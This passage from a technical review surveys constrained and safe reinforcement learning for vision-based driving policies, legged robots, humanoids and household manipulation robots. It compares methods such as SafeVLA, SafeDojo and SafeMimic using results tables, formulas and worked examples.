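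In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model that had already learned from recorded driving. They then trained it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, with a target of 99% of scenes for each. Each target had its own Lagrangian weight, which rose while the model fell short of that target.

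The algorithm by Girgis and colleagues draws several possible paths for the same scene and scores each one relative to the group. It rescales each signal separately before adding them, so that the designers' weights work as intended. Suppose that 1 of 16 paths ends in a collision and 8 of 16 leave the road. The standard deviation is about 0.24 for the collision signal and 0.5 for the road signal. If the algorithm added the signals first and rescaled the total, the collision limit would have only about half the effective weight of the road limit, even if the designers had weighted them equally.

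They tested the model on difficult scenes from NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark based on recorded drives. The table gives results for the real scenes:

| Training method | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 |
| RL with a score of zero for any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.94 |
| An older Lagrangian method | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 |
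| Girgis and colleagues | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 |

No method reached 99% for avoiding collisions or for staying in the drivable area. The zero score was meant as a hard limit, but it made collisions more common. If every path for a scene breaks some rule, they all score zero, so the algorithm can't rank them. The older Lagrangian method avoided collisions better but made less progress. The new method's collision-free rate fell to 85.3% in a second set of scenes, which test whether a model can correct its course.

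Another weakness of a limit on collisions is that it provides a training signal only when the car hits something. Some researchers have tried to get an earlier warning from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description, such as one of an imminent crash. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) includes a run on a simulated racetrack in which the danger score rises several steps before a collision. One run is weak evidence, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found no sign on such a track that the scores rise before collisions. Their method still cut the rate of catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4% in dense simulated traffic, so the scores may improve training without giving any advance warning.

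Lagrangian training can also cause problems in tests with a real vehicle. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which connect a real vehicle to simulated surroundings. Two Lagrangian policies behaved unstably in changing traffic. The researchers attribute this to the weight on cost, which grows rapidly after safety violations and destabilizes learning by making the training updates too large. However, they trained every model with only one random seed.

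| System | Policy uses images | RL trained it | Explicit safety limit in the learning | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | yes | yes | partly; a takeover ends the episode | laboratory |
| Lu and colleagues | no | yes, with imitation | no; penalties | simulation only |
| Gao and colleagues | yes | yes, after imitation | no; penalties | simulation only |
| Li and colleagues | yes | yes, with imitation | no; penalties | field trial |
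| Girgis and colleagues | built on a vision-language model | yes, after imitation | yes; 99% targets | simulation only |

### Why a fleet's crash record doesn't settle the question

A company with vehicles on public roads can count its crashes per million kilometres, but this number reflects the whole service, not just the learned policy. The service may also include rule-based checks that override dangerous commands, lidar and radar, and remote staff who help stuck cars. The company also chooses where, when and in what weather its cars drive.

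Two hypothetical fleets could have the same record with very different policies:

| Per million kilometres | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the policy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that the checks stop | 99% | 99.9% |
| Dangerous commands that the car carries out | 1 | 1 |

Fleet B's policy is ten times as dangerous as Fleet A's, but its better checks make up for the difference. The crash record would be the same whether Fleet A trained its policy under a safety constraint and Fleet B by imitation alone, or the other way round.

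In Wayve's early experiment, random steering required 34 takeovers in 250 metres. As long as the safety driver always reacted in time, a car steering at random would have had no crashes, the same as the trained policy.

If a fleet's crash rate falls after the company starts using RL, RL may not be the cause. The company may also have added a sensor or rewritten its safety checks that year. To isolate the effect of training, it would have to run the old and new policies in the same vehicles, on the same routes and with the same checks, and compare how often the checks or the staff overrode each policy. These interventions are more common than crashes, so a difference would show up sooner.

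The Wayve and Waymo papers describe research from 2018 and 2022, so they don't establish how either company's current vehicles learned to drive. To credit safe RL with the safety record of a Waymo, Wayve, Tesla or Nvidia system, an outsider would need to know which network chooses the vehicle's path, which sensors feed it, whether it was trained with RL, and under what safety constraint. They would also need to know how often the system's safety checks intervened, because even complete training details wouldn't show how much of the safety came from those checks.

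## Which walking robots use vision and safety limits together?

Two four-legged research robots from 2024 combine camera images, RL and explicit safety limits, and both pass all four tests for a full case. One ran at up to 3.1 metres per second, with a backup policy that took over whenever a network predicted trouble. The other climbed, jumped and crawled past obstacles after training under limits on its joints and contacts. Since then, vision and explicit limits have mostly developed separately. Humanoids now climb stairs using camera images, but their published results are mainly success rates. Some robots trained under stated limits sense their surroundings with lidar instead of a camera.

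### What a walking robot must avoid

| Job | Goal | What the robot must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial inspection | Visit a list of gauges and machines and record each one | Hitting people or pipework, slipping through open stairs |
| Search in rubble | Cover broken ground quickly | Falling, trapping a leg, hitting beams overhead |
| Stairs in buildings | Climb and descend, often with a load | Stepping on the edge of a tread, toppling onto someone below |
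| Humanoid factory work | Carry parts and hand them over | Falling near people, hitting them with an arm, dropping the load |

The joint motors in all these robots also have limited torque (turning force) and speed. If a simulator doesn't enforce those limits, a policy can learn movements that would destroy any real motor.

A camera helps a walking robot avoid collisions and place its feet, while sensors in the joints and body measure its posture and movement. A four-legged robot can usually respond to danger by stopping and standing still, but a humanoid that stops at the wrong moment falls over. If a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above its ankles and it topples without bending, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so it has to step onto something solid almost at once.

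### A fast policy with a backup

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms, to run through clutter. The robot's single forward-facing stereo camera produces depth images. A network reduces each image to 11 distances, measured along horizontal lines that fan out across 90 degrees. Three metres from the robot, neighbouring lines are almost half a metre apart, so a thin post can fit between them.

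The researchers trained four networks, all in simulation:

1. **The fast policy** learned by RL to reach a goal among as many as eight pillars. It lost 100 points for a collision and gained points for arriving and for running fast.
2. **The danger estimate** learned from 200,000 runs of the finished fast policy, including runs that ended in collisions.
3. **The recovery policy** learned by RL to follow a commanded speed and turning rate as quickly as possible. It may brake by putting its knees on the ground.
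4. **The distance network** learned to turn simulated depth images into the 11 distances.

The danger estimate V approximates this rule:

V(s) = max{ f(s), min{ g(s), V(s′) } }

- f(s) is 1 if the robot is hitting something in state s, and −1 otherwise.
- g(s) is negative within half a metre of the goal and positive further away. At one metre, it is 0.6.
- s′ is the next state if the fast policy stays in control.

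If a run ends a quarter of a metre from the goal, g is −0.6, and the rule carries that negative value back through every earlier step if the robot hit nothing on the way. A collision sets V to 1, and the steps before it get positive values. Steps in a run that never reaches the goal also get positive values, so a high V can mean that the robot is likely to hit something or likely to fail to reach the goal.

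On the robot, the fast policy keeps control while V is below −0.05. When V reaches that threshold, the software searches for combinations of speed and turning rate that would bring V back below it. It picks the one that takes the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds, and the recovery policy carries it out.

In simulation, He and colleagues compared this system with the fast policy alone and with a single policy trained by a Lagrangian method. They trained three copies of each and tested them in 10,000 runs, with eight obstacles packed into an area of 5.5 by 4 metres.

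| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Fast policy with backup | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Lagrangian policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The backup hardly changed how often the robot reached its destination, but it replaced most of the collisions with timeouts. This is useful in a busy corridor, but less so for a rescue team that needs the robot to reach someone. Adding the same backup to the Lagrangian policy reduced its collision rate to 2.8%, at an average speed of 1.22 metres per second.

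The safety gain depended on how the researchers labelled collisions. A network trained on a signal, f, that jumped from −1 to 1 at each collision estimated danger poorly beside obstacles, so they raised f gradually over the ten steps before each collision. Without this change, the robot collided in 14.7% of runs instead of 5.7%.

The real robot ran in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an open playground, and succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each site. With nine successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The only collision in the corridor happened because the distance network missed objects in the poor light. In filmed runs through a corridor, a hall and an outdoor area, the robot averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second. It also dodged a moving pushchair and a swinging leg.

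The danger estimate was trained only on stationary obstacles. Tairan He and colleagues warn that the robot may not escape an object that moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot. That policy was trained on commands of up to 1.5 metres per second forwards or backwards and 0.3 sideways, so a person jogging towards the robot could hit it. The camera also misses anything behind the robot, and the system doesn't handle stairs or gaps.

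### Limits on the robot's own body

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) used a more fragile robot, Solo-12, which is light, four-legged and 26 centimetres tall, with 3D-printed shells and exposed electronics. Its depth camera captures 48-by-48-pixel images about 30 times a second, and a small on-board computer runs the policy.

The robot is rewarded for moving in the commanded direction, up to the commanded speed, and gets a small bonus for each step it survives. Almost everything else is handled by 15 constraints, including limits on knee or body collisions, the force on each foot, joint torque, joint speed and how far the body leans. These constraints mainly protect the robot, and none of them concerns its distance to a person.

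To enforce the limits, the researchers used a method from *CaT* (2024), whose name stands for "constraints as terminations". At each step, the algorithm calculates

δ = max over all limits of [ p × min(1, excess / largest recent excess) ]

- The excess is how far the robot has gone over a limit, or zero if it hasn't.
- p is the strongest penalty for breaking that limit, between 0 and 1.

The algorithm then multiplies the reward for that step and every later step by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 2 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 4, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and all reward from that step on shrinks by an eighth. If the same excess continues for ten steps, the robot loses about 74% of its later reward.

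Most of the limits start with a low p, which rises during training. Only body collisions and foot forces have a p of 1 throughout. As with the hard version of the HASARD tasks, enforcing limits strictly from the start can prevent learning. *CaT* reports that training failed completely when all the limits were hard.

Chane-Sane and colleagues say they aim to keep the probability of breaking each limit below a chosen level, but that level doesn't appear in the formula for δ. Designers can raise p and measure how often the trained robot breaks a limit, but they can't set that frequency in advance as they could with a cost budget.

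Training had two stages. In the first, an initial policy used RL to learn from an exact map of the ground and the height of any ceiling. It then generated 2 million steps of experience, including the depth images that the camera would have recorded. In the second stage, the final policy used RL to learn from depth images, with half of its training examples coming from the initial policy and half from its own attempts. The safety limits applied throughout. Training took less than 20 hours in total on one graphics processor.

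The final policy can learn actions that differ from its teacher's and suit its camera. In simulation, it did better on every type of obstacle than policies that only copied the teacher. The difference was largest on jumps, where those policies often landed short of the far edge or walked into the gap.

On most simulated levels, the final policy exceeded the torque limit checked in the paper in less than 4% of steps and the lean limit in less than 10%. These figures cover only successful runs, so they exclude falls. Without the limits in the second stage, the robot got further over the obstacles but exceeded the limits so often that the researchers considered the policy unfit for a real machine.

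The real robot made 20 attempts at each obstacle:

| Obstacle | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing a 40 cm step | 17 | 3 |
| Jumping a 35 cm gap | 14 | 6 |
| Crawling under a bar 20 cm above the ground | 20 | 0 |

The paper gives no speeds for these runs. The robot's policy stayed within the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, and damage to the batteries probably made this worse as the trials went on. Neither the simulation nor the constraints included battery current, so the policy had not learned to limit it.

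### Constraints compared with penalties

An engineer can take a torque limit from a motor's data sheet, but not the weight of the penalty for exceeding it, because the right weight depends on all the other rewards. The reward for the fast policy in *Agile But Safe* has 18 weighted terms, several of them for motor limits. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) reports that combining rewards with constraints left only one reward coefficient to tune for several real and simulated legged robots. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties and adapts their weights instead.

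Designers still have to judge which constraints suit the terrain. *CaT* points out that a rule keeping the body level makes sense on a flat floor but is incompatible with climbing stairs. Chane-Sane and colleagues applied their rule only on flat ground and easy obstacles.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements in *LoComposition*. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 in simulation to cross rough ground, and handled its operating limits in different ways. "Steps over a limit" is the worst result for any joint and limit. Energy use is mechanical work divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled.

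| Treatment of the limits | Steps over a limit | Energy use on flat ground | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 0.50% | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| The same limits as penalties | 1.9% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| A standard reward with many terms | 13.3% | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| No limits | 53.4% | 1.53 | 2.5 |

The penalty version is a fairer comparison than the standard reward, which wasn't built around the same limits. Constraints outperformed the penalty version too, without making the robot worse at crossing rough ground. The penalty version broke the 20 newton-metre torque limit about 15 times as often, exceeding it by as much as 37.8 newton-metres. However, the researchers tried only three penalty weights, and only one produced a stable trot. Testing more weights might have narrowed the gap, since a well-chosen penalty nearly matched constraints when Mestres and colleagues taught a humanoid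 to squat.

Constraints on walking style were less useful. When Kordos and colleagues added rules for how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground, energy use rose from 0.28 to 0.43 and the robot could handle only easier terrain. Constraints seem to work better for a robot's actual limits than for preferences about how it should move.

On the real robot, the constrained policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. Its terrain map came from lidar, so it does not count as vision-based here. The researchers say their method gives no formal guarantee of safety while the robot is running.

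### Humanoids that walk from camera images

A humanoid has little room for error when it places its foot on a stair. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a robot slips and falls after stepping on a stair's edge. A depth camera's measurements can be off by a few centimetres, and its images can have holes where it couldn't measure depth. Researchers now often train policies to cope with these errors.

Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, used RL to train a teacher policy with exact ground heights, then trained a student policy to copy it using depth images. They imitated a real camera's flaws in the student's training images by leaving holes where the views from the camera's two lenses would not match, shifting distances by up to 10%, moving the simulated camera by up to 5 centimetres, and delaying the images by two to four frames. The policies ran on two types of humanoid and handled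 stairs, gaps and high platforms.

*StairMaster* (2026) measured how much simulated depth errors in training help a four-legged robot climb hollow stairs, which have open gaps between the treads. The robot trained with these errors succeeded in 93% of attempts at a slope of 37 degrees and 63% at 55 degrees. Without the errors in training, those rates fell to 50% and 17%.

Vision also helps robots climb irregular outdoor stairs. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports 93% success for a policy that receives the height, depth and direction of the steps, estimated from depth images, compared with 20% for a policy without vision.

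Success on regular stairs, though, isn't good evidence that a robot is using its camera. In *STEP* (2026), a humanoid with a depth camera completed 98 of 100 trials on stairs, platforms, gaps and stepping stones. In 20 of those trials, it went up and down 15-centimetre stairs backwards without failing, even though its camera couldn't cover the steps behind it. Both failures came at a 70-centimetre gap, where feeling for the ground doesn't help.

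*CReF* (2026) also tested a humanoid on stairs, platforms and gaps, with 20 trials per task. The robot kept walking when reflections left large holes in the depth image. Other hardware evidence is more limited. *MARCH* (2026) shows a humanoid crossing four stepping stones, but the researchers repeated the attempt until it succeeded and do not claim a success rate.

A success rate counts falls but not near falls, hard landings or overloaded joints. It is also a poor measure of safety for people nearby, because a humanoid can cross a gap without falling and still be unsafe to walk beside.

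### Avoiding collisions with lidar or a separate layer

*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) describes a real humanoid trained under a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with costs based on barrier functions and rewards for smooth, predictable movement around people. The robot avoided fixed and moving obstacles. *Omni-Perception* (2025) trains legged robots to avoid obstacles in every direction, including overhead. Both policies take lidar measurements directly as input and use no camera.

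Lidar can see all around a robot, which removes the blind spots in *Agile But Safe*. But Sun and colleagues argue that lidar updates too slowly for very dynamic movements, and He and colleagues chose a camera because light, cheap cameras deliver images quickly. A robot that works among people may need both lidar and a camera.

Another design adds collision avoidance to an unchanged walking controller. In *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026), a Digit humanoid uses two depth cameras to adjust movement commands before they reach a controller that has no vision. The robot walked, reached and carried objects in demonstrations, with light contact in a few of them. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead applies a safety filter during training, and its robot then avoided obstacles without the filter.

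| System | Policy uses images | RL trained it | Explicit safety limit or estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | yes | yes | yes; learned danger estimate | field trial |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | yes | yes | yes; limits on joints and contacts | laboratory |
| Kordos and colleagues | no; lidar | yes | yes; limits on joints and posture | laboratory |
| *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* | no; lidar | yes | yes; collision costs | laboratory |
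| Sun and colleagues | yes | yes, through a teacher | not shown | field trial |

### Inspection robots in service

ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics sell four-legged robots for industrial inspection. Their reported use of deep RL for leg control fits at least three different designs:

| Input to the learned leg policy | What it can learn to avoid | What other software must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and motion sensors only | Falls after a slip or stumble, overloaded joints | People, obstacles, stairs and drops ahead |
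| Joint sensors and a terrain map | Bad footholds as well | People and obstacles that the map leaves out |
| Joint sensors and camera images | Anything visible that the training covered | Blind spots |

An inspection robot of the first kind may have several cameras and steer around people reliably, but a separate planner would do the steering. To place a product in this table, a buyer would have to ask the maker what inputs the leg policy receives.

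At least one robot, the one used in *StairMaster*, came with a built-in RL controller that works without vision. *StairMaster* tested this controller for comparison, and it climbed the 37-degree hollow stairs in 47% of attempts and never climbed the 55-degree ones. Even the camera-based policy would need to improve for daily work on such stairs. With a 93% success rate per flight, a robot that climbs ten flights a day would fail at least once on about half of its days.

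## Which robots in homes and hospitals learn this way?

Research robots have learned to put bread in a toaster, wipe a whiteboard and store food in a fridge, each with some protection against accidents. Of the projects described below, only *SafeDojo* clearly passes all four tests for a full case, and the only harm it limits is touching an obstacle. The real robots worked in laboratories, and the medical example ran in a simulated colon. This research doesn't show whether any home or hospital robot on sale learned this way.

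### Harms that are not collisions

Most of the cost functions in earlier sections count collisions or measure closeness to something, but a robot in a kitchen or on a hospital ward can do serious harm without hitting anything.

| Harm | What the limit must take into account | What a camera may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a glass | How fragile the object is, how hard the robot grips it | Force |
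| Spilling a drink | Fill level, tilt, acceleration | Liquid inside an opaque cup |
| Cutting someone | What the robot is holding, where the blade points | A blade behind the robot's own hand |
| Leaving a hob on | Whether the heat is on, and for how long | A hot plate that looks like a cold one |
| Tearing tissue | Force and stretch | The point of contact, behind an instrument |

When a robot carries a glass of water 7 centimetres wide, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, an acceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared tilts the surface enough for the water to reach the rim. If the water is only half a centimetre below the rim, the limit drops to 1.4, and sloshing lowers both figures. A policy trained only to avoid obstacles is not trained to slow down for a full glass.

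Leaving a hob on is harder to penalise because the harm comes later. If each training episode ends when the robot serves the meal, the training never penalises a fire that might start an hour afterwards. The designers would have to add a penalty for leaving the kitchen with the hob on.

A care robot also has to work within reach of people. It could not hand anyone a cup if it kept the warehouse cart's one-metre gap, so its safety limits have to cover speed, force and what it is holding.

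### SafeVLA: five risks in simulated homes

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to find and fetch things in simulated homes without causing damage. They started with a model that had learned by copying expert runs in a simulator. The model receives images from two cameras and an instruction in words, and chooses one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres or turning the gripper by 10 degrees.

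A policy can learn to avoid a risk only if it meets that risk in training. The researchers therefore used 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and defined five kinds of unsafe event:

| Risk | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot hits something in a confined space |
| Blind spot | It hits something it saw recently but can no longer see |
| Fragile collection | It touches and disturbs an item in a tight cluster of objects |
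| Critical point | It makes a precariously placed object move or fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs an item on a list of hazards |

To find precarious objects, the simulator pushes every object slightly, records which ones move, and puts them back. The last risk covers only contact, so a robot that turned on a hob in some other way and left it on would not be penalised.

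The robot did much worse when the researchers repeated the training in simple one-room scenes without the risky situations. Its average cost in testing was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and it found its target in 65% of runs instead of 87%. Some of that difference may come from each scene having only one room, rather than from the lack of risky situations.

Each unsafe event adds 1 to the cost. If an event unfolds over several steps, the algorithm charges it to the last one. The training then follows the CMDP, with the five costs added together under one budget and one Lagrangian weight, w. The signal that tells the model whether to repeat an action is

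(A_r − w × A_c) / (1 + w)

- A_r is how much more reward the action brought than the policy usually gets in that situation.
- A_c is the same comparison for cost.

When the weight w is 0, the signal depends only on reward, and when w is 9, cost makes up nine tenths of it. Dividing by 1 + w keeps the updates from growing with the weight.

For the budget, Zhang and colleagues took 20% of the cost that an existing RL method called FLaRe, which has no safety limit, settled at. In the object-finding task, this gave about 2.3 unsafe events per run. The researchers then tested the model in simulated houses that it had not trained in:

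| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43% | 13.5 | 86% | 10.3 | 14% | 14.0 |
| RL without a safety limit | 82% | 12.4 | 91% | 7.1 | 61% | 43.4 |
| RL with a fixed penalty | 75% | 4.8 | 92% | 7.5 | 45% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87% | 1.9 | 93% | 0.4 | 64% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA had 84% fewer unsafe events across the three tasks than RL without a safety limit, and slightly higher success rates. But it averaged eight unsafe events per fetch. At that rate, a household that asked for ten things a day would have about 80 unsafe events, although most would probably be bumps.

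The paper also breaks the cost down by type of risk:

| Risk | Imitation only | RL without a safety limit | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.45 | 7.79 | 0.54 |
| Blind spot | 5.05 | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Fragile collection | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Critical point | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

After RL with a safety limit, the robot disturbed dangerous equipment more often than after ordinary RL, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five risks. Over 200 test runs, the averages would amount to about 13 events instead of 4, few enough that chance may have played a part. This weakness is also unsurprising because dangerous equipment made up only about 0.2% of the total cost under ordinary RL, and a policy could therefore meet the shared budget without reducing this risk at all. A separate budget for each risk,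 like the three targets that Girgis and colleagues set for driving, would prevent that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later work weight events by severity.

The model stayed fairly safe even when given unfamiliar goals and instructions that it almost never managed to carry out. Its average safety cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for RL without a safety limit. In a group of unfamiliar simulated scenes that included hospitals and kitchens, it succeeded in 32% of tasks at an average cost of 0.4, while the unconstrained model had the same success rate and a cost of 3.5. Changing the colours of walls, floors and doors caused more trouble, raising the cost of the fetching task to 15.3.

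The researchers also asked GPT-4 to propose new kinds of unsafe behaviour from records of the robot's runs. SafeVLA showed less of this behaviour too. For example, objects fell 0.19 times per run instead of 0.68. But the original five definitions already covered more than 95% of the events in each new category, so this is weak evidence that the model avoids kinds of harm it never trained on.

In its real-world trial, SafeVLA ran on a robot with two arms, two hands and a camera. The robot picked up objects and avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but the paper gives no success rate or safety-violation score. The robot's software converted the camera images into estimates of each object's position and orientation, which it then passed to the policy. SafeVLA therefore meets the first test fully only in simulation.

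### What the budget leaves open

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training is enough. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, gives SafeVLA as an example of combining the task and its safety limits in a single training objective, without a filter at run time. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft objective and that nothing enforces the limits once the robot is running. It proposes AEGIS, a layer that checks a VLA's actions against explicit geometric limits and needs no further training.

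*ShieldVLA* (2026) still handles safety during training but does not trade reward against cost. It learns to estimate from images whether the robot can still stay safe. When the robot can, it is trained to do the task, and when it is near danger, it is trained mainly to recover. The running robot in *Agile But Safe* similarly uses a danger estimate and a recovery policy. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and increased the success rate by 0.13.

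*ShieldVLA* also gets its safety labels from a vision-language model, which scores situations against written criteria. This could help with harms such as spills, which are easier for a designer to describe in words than in geometry. The scores would still depend on how well the model assesses the picture.

### SafeDojo: collisions in a predicted video

*SafeDojo* trains a VLA inside a world model that predicts video. One round of training has five steps:

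1. The VLA proposes 16 courses of action for the same image and instruction.
2. A video model predicts what the camera would show, eight movements at a time.
3. One network judges from each predicted picture whether the task has succeeded. Another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each movement.
4. The cost of a course of action is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
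5. The algorithm makes the better courses of action more likely. It adapts the method that Girgis and colleagues used for driving, with a Lagrangian weight on cost and a budget of 0.2 for the average cost.

The budget of 0.2 limits the average cost, not the collision rate. If 3 of the 16 courses of action were certain to involve contact for at least 16 movements and the others involved none, the average cost would be 0.19, which is within budget. After training, the predicted cost averaged 0.10. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that the robot satisfies the original constraint in use.

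For each group of four simulated tasks, the world model and the safety network learned from 1,500 recorded attempts, half of them with collisions. For the real arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no examples of accidents. The arms had to put a bowl on a plate, pick out an apple, put bread in a toaster, stack blocks and stack blocks with two arms. A box stood in the way each time. Each method had ten attempts at each task, 50 in all:

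| Method | Simulation: completed | Simulation: completed without a collision | Real arms: completed | Real arms: completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18% | 16% |
| RL in a world model, no safety limit (WoVR) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 76% | 70% |

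The simulation figures are for obstacles placed near the target, as in training. When obstacles were further away but in the arm's path, SafeDojo's lead nearly disappeared. It completed 49.6% of tasks without a collision, compared with 49.5% for SafeVLA's method.

On the real arms, WoVR completed 33 tasks but touched the box in 22 of them, while SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 and touched it in 3 of those 38. This is the clearest evidence in this section that an explicit limit changes what a real robot does. However, with only 50 attempts, the true rate at which SafeDojo completes the task without touching the box could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The results don't show how often the arm touched the box in SafeDojo's 12 failed attempts.

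In simulated tasks close to the training conditions, the AEGIS filter avoided collisions in an average of 82% of attempts, compared with 73% for SafeDojo, but it often failed to finish the task. A household might accept unfinished tasks in exchange for fewer collisions if the robot carries knives, but not if it clears plates.

SafeDojo's performance also depends on the starting weight for safety penalties, which someone has to choose. On one simulated task, the safe success rate was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The weight adjusts automatically during training, but training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value.

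The safety network learned from yes-or-no collision labels, so it can't distinguish a light brush against a curtain from a blow that breaks a vase. The researchers list the lack of information on force and distance as a limitation.

### Learning on the real robot

A simulator can't easily reproduce a sponge, a marker stain or a bag of rubbish. In *SLAC* (simulation-pretrained latent action space), Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) therefore used simulation only to teach a robot a set of useful movements, then had it learn its tasks in the real world. The method is unrelated to the Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic behind Safe SLAC.

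The robot, a Tiago, has a wheeled base, two arms and a camera that also measures depth. In a rough simulation that took less than 20 minutes to build, it first learned movements that each affect one thing, such as the position of its base or a hand. It also received this safety reward, which is never positive:

−0.01 × |a|² − 0.1 × |a − a′|² − 0.2 × (collision) − 0.05 × (excessive force)

- a is the current action, and a′ is the one before it.
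- The collision and force terms are 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

The second term discourages jerky movement. Because everything is added into one sum, the weights also determine how heavily each kind of harm counts relative to the others. One collision carries the same penalty as four steps of excessive force, or as one change of action of size 1.4.

The second stage took place on the real robot. A new policy received the camera's measurements, reduced to 50 points in space, and chose among the movements it already had. Each choice lasted about five seconds, so 50 minutes of practice required only about 600 decisions, which is why RL could succeed so quickly. Hu and colleagues compared the result with learning from scratch on the real robot and with training a policy in simulation and then refining it on the real one. Unsafe events are totals for the 50 minutes of real training:

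| Task | SLAC: successes in 10 | SLAC: unsafe events | From scratch: successes | From scratch: unsafe events | Simulation, then refinement: successes | Simulation, then refinement: unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 34 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 37 |
| Push rubbish onto a tray | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 26 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 33 |

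Five unsafe events in 200 minutes is a good record for a robot that is still learning. Four of them happened in the only task with an obstacle that was missing from the simulation, so the robot had to learn about it in the real world.

SLAC fails the third test because it uses penalties but sets no limit. Its results also come from a robot that stood in front of a table or a whiteboard, a much simpler setting than a home with children and pets.

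### Checking a movement before trying it

A household robot could also learn by watching. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, had a Tiago robot copy a task from a single video of a person. A robot can't simply repeat human movements, because its arms bend differently and its grip is different, so it has to experiment. SafeMimic checks each movement before the robot tries it:

1. Software divides the video into stages, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object.
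2. For each stage, the robot generates several movements similar to the person's.
3. A set of networks estimates from depth measurements and joint readings how likely each movement is to cause a particular failure. The failures are collisions of the arm or the base, joint limits, excessive force, a lost grip and a dropped object.
4. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest predicted risk.
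5. If every movement looks too risky, the robot reverses its last one and tries another way. After 50 unsuccessful movements, it goes back and changes its grip.

The networks learned about accidents in simulation, from random and deliberately flawed movements, so no real robot had to cause any.

Bahety and colleagues tested a robot five times on each of seven tasks, including putting an item in a fridge, loading an oven and storing something in a drawer. The robot completed every task in at least two of its five trials, and some tasks in all five. Changing its grip was essential in six of the seven tasks. When the robot copied the person's movements directly, it completed none of the tasks.

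A person watching the robot judged 0.6% of its actions unsafe when it explored with the checks, compared with 14.2% without them. But the robot needs many actions to learn a task. If each action had an independent 0.6% chance of being unsafe, a sequence of 100 would have a 45% chance of including at least one unsafe action.

The researchers point out that reversing a movement can close a drawer again but can't undo a dropped object. The six failure types also leave out some obvious household accidents, such as an overflowing sink, even though one task ends when the robot turns on a tap over a saucepan.

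SafeMimic passes the third test because it learns to estimate danger. It doesn't clearly pass the second, since the robot samples movements and checks them instead of following a policy trained by RL. After a success, another network learns to repeat what worked, which reduces the exploration needed next time.

### Inside the body

A medical robot often has to touch what it must not harm. In tissue retraction, for example, an instrument holds tissue aside so a surgeon can reach what lies behind it. Counting every contact as unsafe would rule out the task, so the limit has to apply to force or stretch, and the safe amount varies with the tissue.

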